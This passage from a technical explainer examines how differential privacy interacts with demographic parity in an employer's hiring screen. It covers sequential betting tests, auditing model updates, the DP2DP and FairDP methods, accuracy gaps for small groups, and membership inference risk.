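where h_A and h_B are 1 if the screen selects that applicant and 0 if not, and s is a stake she chooses before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.1 and a limit of five percentage points, she gains 9.5% if the screen selects only the applicant from group A, and loses 10.5% if it selects only the one from group B. If it treats both alike, she loses 0.5%.

If the true gap is at or below the limit, these bets can't make money on average, and the chance that she ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, by Ville's inequality. A second sceptic bets that the screen favours group B by more than the limit. If the employer raises an alarm when either sceptic reaches $40, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the test lasts or how often anyone checks the results.

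The stakes must not be negative. Chugg and colleagues' formula for this version of the test allows them to be, but a sceptic who used negative stakes would profit when the gap was well below the limit, so the employer would raise an alarm about a fair screen.

If the gap is nine points, as in the second city, a sceptic who knew the best fixed stake would need about 1,650 pairs on average to reach $40. In practice she has to learn the stake from earlier results, so she needs more pairs. The employer's planned check used 1,700 people from each group, so continuous monitoring doesn't necessarily require far more data.

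Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data, using true positive rates rather than selection rates. Repeating an ordinary test without a correction raised false alarms far too often, in some cases about half the time or more. Betting kept to the intended false alarm rate and usually found violations sooner than repeated tests with a correction.

The protection against false alarms still holds if the population or the screen changes during the test, as long as the gap never exceeds the limit. If the gap rises above the limit and stays there, the test will eventually detect it, but a short violation may pass unnoticed. A sceptic who lost most of her money during two good years will take longer to detect a problem in the third. The employer could start a new test every year, but each one would carry its own 5% risk of a false alarm. The employer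 should also keep publishing ordinary intervals for the gap, because the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the gap is small.

### New versions of the screen

When the employer updates the screen, it can immediately run the old and new versions on the same stored applications and compare their gaps. Suppose the update changes the decision for 2% of group A and 3% of group B. The gap can't change by more than five points, and it will change by less if, within a group, some applicants go from rejected to selected and others from selected to rejected. With 1,700 people from each group, the standard error of the change is only about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the gap itself, because the two versions agree on almost everyone. If the employer uses the same applications to choose among many versions, the results will look better than they should, as with any reused test set.

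An outside audit can take several months, and the owner may need to update the model in the meantime. Earlier work required the updated model to give the same answers on the audited sample, which in practice ruled out any meaningful change. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, have the owner declare a set of models it might adopt. The auditor then uses the sample to find models in that set with the same parity gap as the audited model. Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible for any finite set of models, but not for every set of unlimited complexity.

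An update with the same gap as the original screen is acceptable only if the original gap was acceptable. If the audited screen has a gap of nine points, every replacement that the auditor approves on these terms will also have a nine-point gap. The match also holds only for the population that supplied the audit sample, so if the employer opens an office in a third city, it will need applications from that city to check the gap there.

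## What happens when one model must meet both

The employer has promised its 20,000 past applicants differential privacy with ε = 1, and it wants to promise a regulator that the parity gap is below five percentage points. It can make both promises about the same screen, as long as it doesn't claim that training will always produce a fair screen, whatever the data.

### Why parity cannot be certain

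Suppose the employer wants a training procedure that satisfies pure differential privacy and always returns a screen with a gap of exactly zero. To set sampling error aside, let the dataset contain everyone in the population. Changing one record can shrink the probability of a given screen by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing k records can shrink it by a factor of at most e^(kε), so a positive probability may become tiny but never zero. Since enough changes turn any dataset into any other, the procedure could return any screen for every dataset if it could return that screen for one.

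Every possible screen would therefore need a gap of zero in every population. A screen that selects only applicants with a degree has a gap of 100 points if everyone in group A has a degree and nobody in group B does. Any other screen that treats two kinds of applicant differently will also have a gap if one group contains only the first kind and the other group only the second. Only screens that give everyone the same chance of selection would meet the requirement, and they are useless for choosing between applicants.

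In 2019, Rachel Cummings and three co-authors showed that differential privacy conflicts with equal true positive rates, a different criterion from the equal selection rates that demographic parity requires. *FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) cites their work as showing that perfect fairness is impossible under differential privacy. That is true of a procedure that has to be fair every time, but a particular private model can still happen to have a gap of zero.

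A tolerance of five points doesn't remove the conflict, because the same population still produces a gap of 100. The employer also has to accept a small chance of failure. Suppose it draws up a list of candidate screens without looking at the records. Group A is about five times as large as group B, so the employer scores each candidate by the difference between a fifth of the number it selects from group A and the number it selects from group B. One applicant can change this score by at most 1. The employer then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to

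e^(−ε · score / 2).

This satisfies pure differential privacy. A screen with a nine-point gap scores about 300 higher than one with no gap, so at ε = 1 it is more than 10⁶⁰ times less likely to be picked. The unfair screen remains possible, as the argument above requires, but the employer will never see it. A practical score would also count mistakes, to avoid picking a screen that is fair but useless. Cummings and her co-authors likewise showed that a private procedure can learn a classifier that is approximately fair with high probability.

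The argument for the conflict assumes δ = 0. The employer's δ is above zero, but its training adds Gaussian noise at every step, which could in principle produce any parameters from any data, so its screen can't be guaranteed to satisfy parity either.

### Whether privacy helps parity carry over to new people

Private training should reduce fairness overfitting, and we can use the earlier bound to calculate how strong a guarantee privacy gives here. The bound depends on κ, the limit on how much information the model contains about its training records.

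If the records are independent, pure differential privacy implies

κ ≤ ε²n/2.

For independent records, the total information is at most the sum of what the model reveals about each record to someone who knows all the others. Pure differential privacy limits each term to ε²/2. The table shows the result for 20,000 records when group B makes up a sixth of the population.

| ε | Upper limit on κ | Bound on the average difference between the training gap and the population gap |
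|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 360 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 36 points |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.7 points |

A gap can't exceed 100 points, so the bound at ε = 1 is uninformative. The bound at ε = 0.01 is informative, but the noise required would probably hide anything the screen could learn from 20,000 people. Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem, because the limit on κ grows in proportion to n. However large the dataset, the bound stays above 360 points at ε = 1 and above 3.6 at ε = 0.01. The bell-curve description of the employer's training, with μ = 0.27, gives a tighter bound of 97 points, which is still too loose to be useful.

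These bounds are pessimistic. If the best attacker guesses right only 55% of the time, the screen can't have memorised many applicants, so private training probably reduces fairness overfitting. Less overfitting makes the training gap a more reliable estimate of the test gap, but it doesn't make the training gap smaller.

The privacy guarantee also has to cover the whole record. Two earlier methods for combining privacy and fairness, by Matthew Jagielski and others in 2019 and Andrew Lowy and others in 2023, protect only group membership, as Say and colleagues point out. Zamani and colleagues explain that a model can then memorise everything else in the record, so this protection puts no useful limit on κ.

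### How DP2DP works

DP2DP enforces parity directly rather than relying on this link between privacy and parity. It does so in a separate phase, with its own noise and data from a different group of people.

In the first phase, the developer uses records with known outcomes to train a model that estimates each person's probability of each outcome, such as being suitable for the job. The developer can train with private gradient descent, or train normally and then add noise once to the model's parameters. If the employer instead added fresh noise to every new applicant's probability, each answer would be a further release about the training data, and the privacy losses would add up.

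The second phase turns the probabilities into decisions, using a dataset with people's features and groups but not their outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, it sets a cut-off for each group:

cut-off for A = 1/2 + c/(2π_A), cut-off for B = 1/2 − c/(2π_B).

Here π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population, and the algorithm has to find c. With shares of 5/6 and 1/6 and c = 0.03, group A's cut-off rises from 50% to 51.8%, and group B's falls from 50% to 41%. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because moving it closes the gap while changing fewer decisions.

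1. The program calculates each group's share of the second dataset and adds noise.
2. It draws a batch of people. For each place in the batch, it picks a group at random, with equal chances, and then a person from that group.
3. It measures the gap between the two groups in the batch and adds noise. The measurement uses a smoothed version of the decisions, as gradient descent requires.
4. If the noisy gap is above the target, it moves the cut-offs to reduce the gap. It then returns to step 2 with a new batch.

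The two phases use different people's records, so their privacy budgets don't accumulate. If each phase satisfies ε = 1, so does the whole procedure. If someone's record were in both datasets, their guarantee would weaken to ε = 2.

A simplified calculation shows why privacy can add little error in the second phase. Suppose the employer sets aside 4,000 past applicants, 660 of them from group B, and counts how many people in each group a proposed pair of cut-offs would select. At a selection rate of 30%, sampling error alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 2.0 percentage points. Noise for ε = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 9.7 people in each count, raises this to 2.5 points. With ten times as many people, the noise would raise the error only from 0.62 to 0.64 points. This is because the effect of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of people, while sampling error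 is inversely proportional only to its square root. DP2DP takes many noisy measurements, so privacy adds more error than in this example, but the same principle applies.

DP2DP sets a separate cut-off for each group, which US law prohibits in hiring. Say and colleagues leave for future work a version that doesn't use group membership when making decisions.

### One algorithm with two theorems

Say and colleagues prove a privacy theorem and a parity theorem for DP2DP. N is the number of people in the second dataset.

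| | Privacy theorem | Parity theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A limit on privacy loss, which converts to ε and δ | An average gap of at most the target plus C · log N/√N |
| Data covered | Any dataset of N people | Random samples of N people from one population |
| What the probabilities cover | The noise and the choice of batches | The noise, the choice of batches and the draw of the sample |
| In a new population | The people in the data keep their protection | The gap can be any size |

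The parity theorem holds regardless of the first model's quality, because cut-offs can equalise selection rates for almost any set of scores. Privacy slows convergence to the target by at most a factor of log N, compared with the best method without privacy. But the employer can't get a number to promise from the theorem, since C depends on the noise, the group sizes and other quantities. Even if C were 1, the average gap with 20,000 people could be seven percentage points above the target.

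The published experiments also fall outside the parity theorem's conditions. On the Adult census data, the second dataset had about 9,800 people, so the bound in the table requires N², or about 95 million, steps, but the experiments used 100. For the amount of smoothing used, the theorem as stated also requires a fixed step size of at most 0.00002, while the step size in the experiments shrank from 1 to 0.1. The evidence that DP2DP achieves parity on real data is therefore the parity gap that Say and colleagues measured on held-out test data.

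Those measurements are encouraging. On Adult, with gender as the group, DP2DP was run 15 times at each of ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. It made fewer errors than earlier private methods at a similar or smaller parity gap, and its results stayed close to those of the non-private version. It did better even than the method by Lowy and others, which protects less of each record. On artificial data with six possible outcomes, the private version at ε = 0.46 also stayed close to the non-private one, even when the data were extremely biased.

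However, the calculated ε is too low for small groups. The theorem assumes that everyone in the second dataset is equally likely to be in a batch, but the algorithm picks the group first. If group B makes up a sixth of the dataset, its members appear three times as often as the theorem assumes. If a group had only one member, that person's record would fill about half of every batch, and the definition of differential privacy covers such datasets too. The developer could instead draw everyone at the same rate, but each record from the small group would then need more weight, and hiding its influence would take more noise.

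### FairDP's certificate

FairDP, by Tran and colleagues, uses group membership only during training. At each step it makes a copy of the model for each group and updates that copy on the group's records, with clipping and noise. It then averages the copies with equal weight. Each person belongs to only one group, so the groups' privacy budgets are not summed. The finished model doesn't take group membership as an input, which makes it easier for a US employer to use than DP2DP.

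Tran and colleagues also use the privacy noise to prove a limit on the parity gap. The noise makes each person's final score partly random, so nobody's chance of selection can be too close to 0% or 100%. Leaving out some small terms, the limit is

gap ≤ erf( M / (√2 · σ₀) ),

where M is the maximum length of the weights in the model's last layer, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise in those weights, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. To certify a gap below five points, σ₀ would have to be about 16 times M, and the decisions would be almost pure noise. With M = 0.1, the smallest value in their experiments, a learning rate of 0.005, and the employer's noise multiplier of 4 with 100 people from each group in a batch, σ₀ is only 0.00014. The certified limit is then 100 points. Even a low limit would apply to an average over possible noise draws, while the employer would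 use a model from a single draw.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is a worst case and may not be tight. They therefore add an empirical certificate, which estimates each group's selection rate from the training data and allows a margin for sampling error. It assumes that the people the model will be used on come from the same population as the training data. The certificate still held in some tests where they changed the mix of groups and outcomes, but it is not proven to hold in those cases.

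On Adult, an ordinary model had a gap of 7.9 points between women and men. FairDP reduced it to 2.5 points at ε = 2 and 1.4 points at ε = 0.5, while accuracy fell by about 4% on average. Tran and colleagues conclude that privacy enhances fairness. The gap may instead shrink because noise makes the scores less informative, so the model treats everyone more alike. In another of their experiments, reducing M from 1 to 0.25 cut the gap from 2.7 points to zero, but accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, just below the 76% that a model would achieve by rejecting everyone.

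A parity gap cannot exceed the higher of the two selection rates, so a model that selects almost nobody will have a small gap. Developers should publish both rates along with the gap.

Experiments with FairDP and DP2DP both used Adult at ε = 0.5, but with different models and data splits, so the results don't show which is better. DP2DP has the practical advantage that the developer can choose the target gap.

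### Accuracy gaps and parity gaps

Private training can harm small groups even when the parity gap stays small. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and two co-authors reported that private gradient descent reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding in later work on private training.

With the employer's settings, an average batch of 200 contains 167 people from group A and 33 from group B. At a clipping threshold of 1, a pattern found only in group A can contribute up to 167 to the total gradient, and one found only in group B at most 33. The noise is equally strong in both cases, so it obscures group B's patterns first. Clipping can make this worse, because if the model fits group B poorly, that group's gradients tend to be longer and clipping shortens them more.

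A screen can become less accurate for group B without selecting a smaller share of it. In the employer's home city, the screen selects 28% of each group and classifies 84% of people correctly. If noise removes everything the screen learned about group B, and the screen then selects 28% of that group at random, its accuracy for group B falls to 59%. The accuracy gap is now 25 points, but the parity gap is still zero.

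Demelius and colleagues also found that when private training harmed one group more on one measure, it did not necessarily do so on another. Choosing the training settings on private models, rather than copying them from non-private ones, could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the disparities.

Paul Mangold and three co-authors proved in 2023 that differential privacy can change a model's fairness by only a limited amount, which is smaller when fewer people are close to the decision boundary. For example, if noise in the screen can change the decisions for only 2% of each group, the parity gap can change by at most four percentage points. Say and colleagues point out that this limits only the change from the ordinary model, which may already have been unfair.

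Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, found that private training often improved fairness measures because accuracy fell for everyone. They compared ordinary and private random forests, which combine many decision trees, on records from a bank's marketing campaign. Among people whose true outcome was favourable, accuracy fell by 55 points for those under 25 and by 43 points for everyone else, leaving it below 5% in both age groups. The private model missed nearly everyone it should have selected, so the gap in true positive rates between the age groups couldn't exceed five points. Accuracy rose for people with unfavourable outcomes, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden much of the damage.

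### Fairness corrections on private synthetic data

A developer can create artificial records with differential privacy and train any number of models on them, instead of training each model privately. Training on these records doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because of the post-processing property. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether standard fairness methods still work on such data. Their main generator, AIM, repeatedly picks a few columns of the real data, counts how often each combination of values occurs, and adds noise to the counts. It then draws artificial records from a distribution that fits the noisy counts.

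The experiments covered eight fairness methods and three kinds of model on four datasets, with ε from 0.05 to 20. The table shows how adding a fairness method to a model trained on private data changed the absolute gaps between groups.

| Gap between groups | Average change | Share of comparisons in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (parity gap) | −8.8 points | 74% |
| True positive rate | −11.9 points | 73% |
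| Accuracy | +2.0 points | 40% |

The fairness methods usually reduced the parity gap, but more often than not they failed to reduce the accuracy gap. All of the nearly 21,000 comparisons came from four datasets, one of them artificial, so the average is less certain than one might expect from so many comparisons, and another dataset could behave differently.

Methods that adjust a finished model's decisions gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. One of the two most reliable methods changes decisions only for people close to the cut-off. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that such methods do well because they don't have to learn a correction from distorted records. Methods that add a fairness constraint during training kept most of the accuracy but reduced the gaps less. One method that re-encodes the data brought the parity gap close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS,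 its re-encoding sometimes left only one of the two outcomes in the data, so a model could not learn to tell them apart.

Adjusting a finished model's decisions can also create a privacy problem. In the main experiments, the adjustments used real records from a separate 20% of people, whom the generator's guarantee didn't cover. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the experiments using privately generated records instead, they reached the same conclusions about which methods worked best, so the employer has little reason to leave those people unprotected.

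### Unequal risk of identification

Fairness methods can also change how easily an attacker can tell who was in the training data. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, a 2026 paper, cites work by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri that found a tension between enforcing parity and keeping this membership inference risk low. One possible reason is that a model can close a training gap by memorising people from the small group, as in the earlier example of a screen that learned to recognise 264 applicants. It would then be easier to tell that those people were in the training data.

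Suleymanov and colleagues found no such simple rule. They attacked several kinds of model on six real datasets, with and without five fairness methods. Enforcing fairness constraints during training reduced the risk for random forests but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. Weighting records differently reduced the risk slightly for the simpler models. Adjusting the finished model's predictions brought attacks down to about the level of guessing, but it changed accuracy unpredictably from group to group. It also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an attacker who obtained it could attack it as before.

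Small groups were generally the most exposed, whichever fairness method the researchers used. They attribute this to each record in a small group accounting for a larger share of what the model learns about that group.

Differential privacy reduced attack success to within two points of guessing for most subgroups, with every fairness method. It also limits everyone's risk to the same maximum, but actual risks below that maximum can differ, and they can differ more when ε is high. On COMPAS, every subgroup stayed protected except White defendants with the favourable outcome. Attacks on them stayed near guessing with only one of the five fairness methods at ε = 3, and with none at ε = 5. The model's accuracy for these defendants also fell by up to 49 points.

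A fairness method can break the privacy guarantee if the developer applies it at the wrong point in training. Suppose the employer gives each record from group B five times the normal weight. If the program applies the weight before clipping, no record can contribute more than the clipping threshold, and ε stays the same. If it applies the weight after clipping, one record can contribute five times the threshold. For people in group B, the noise multiplier is effectively 0.8 instead of 4, so ε is above the 5.8 calculated earlier for a multiplier of 1. The weight also has to come from public figures or noisy counts, because the exact group sizes would reveal something about the people in the data.
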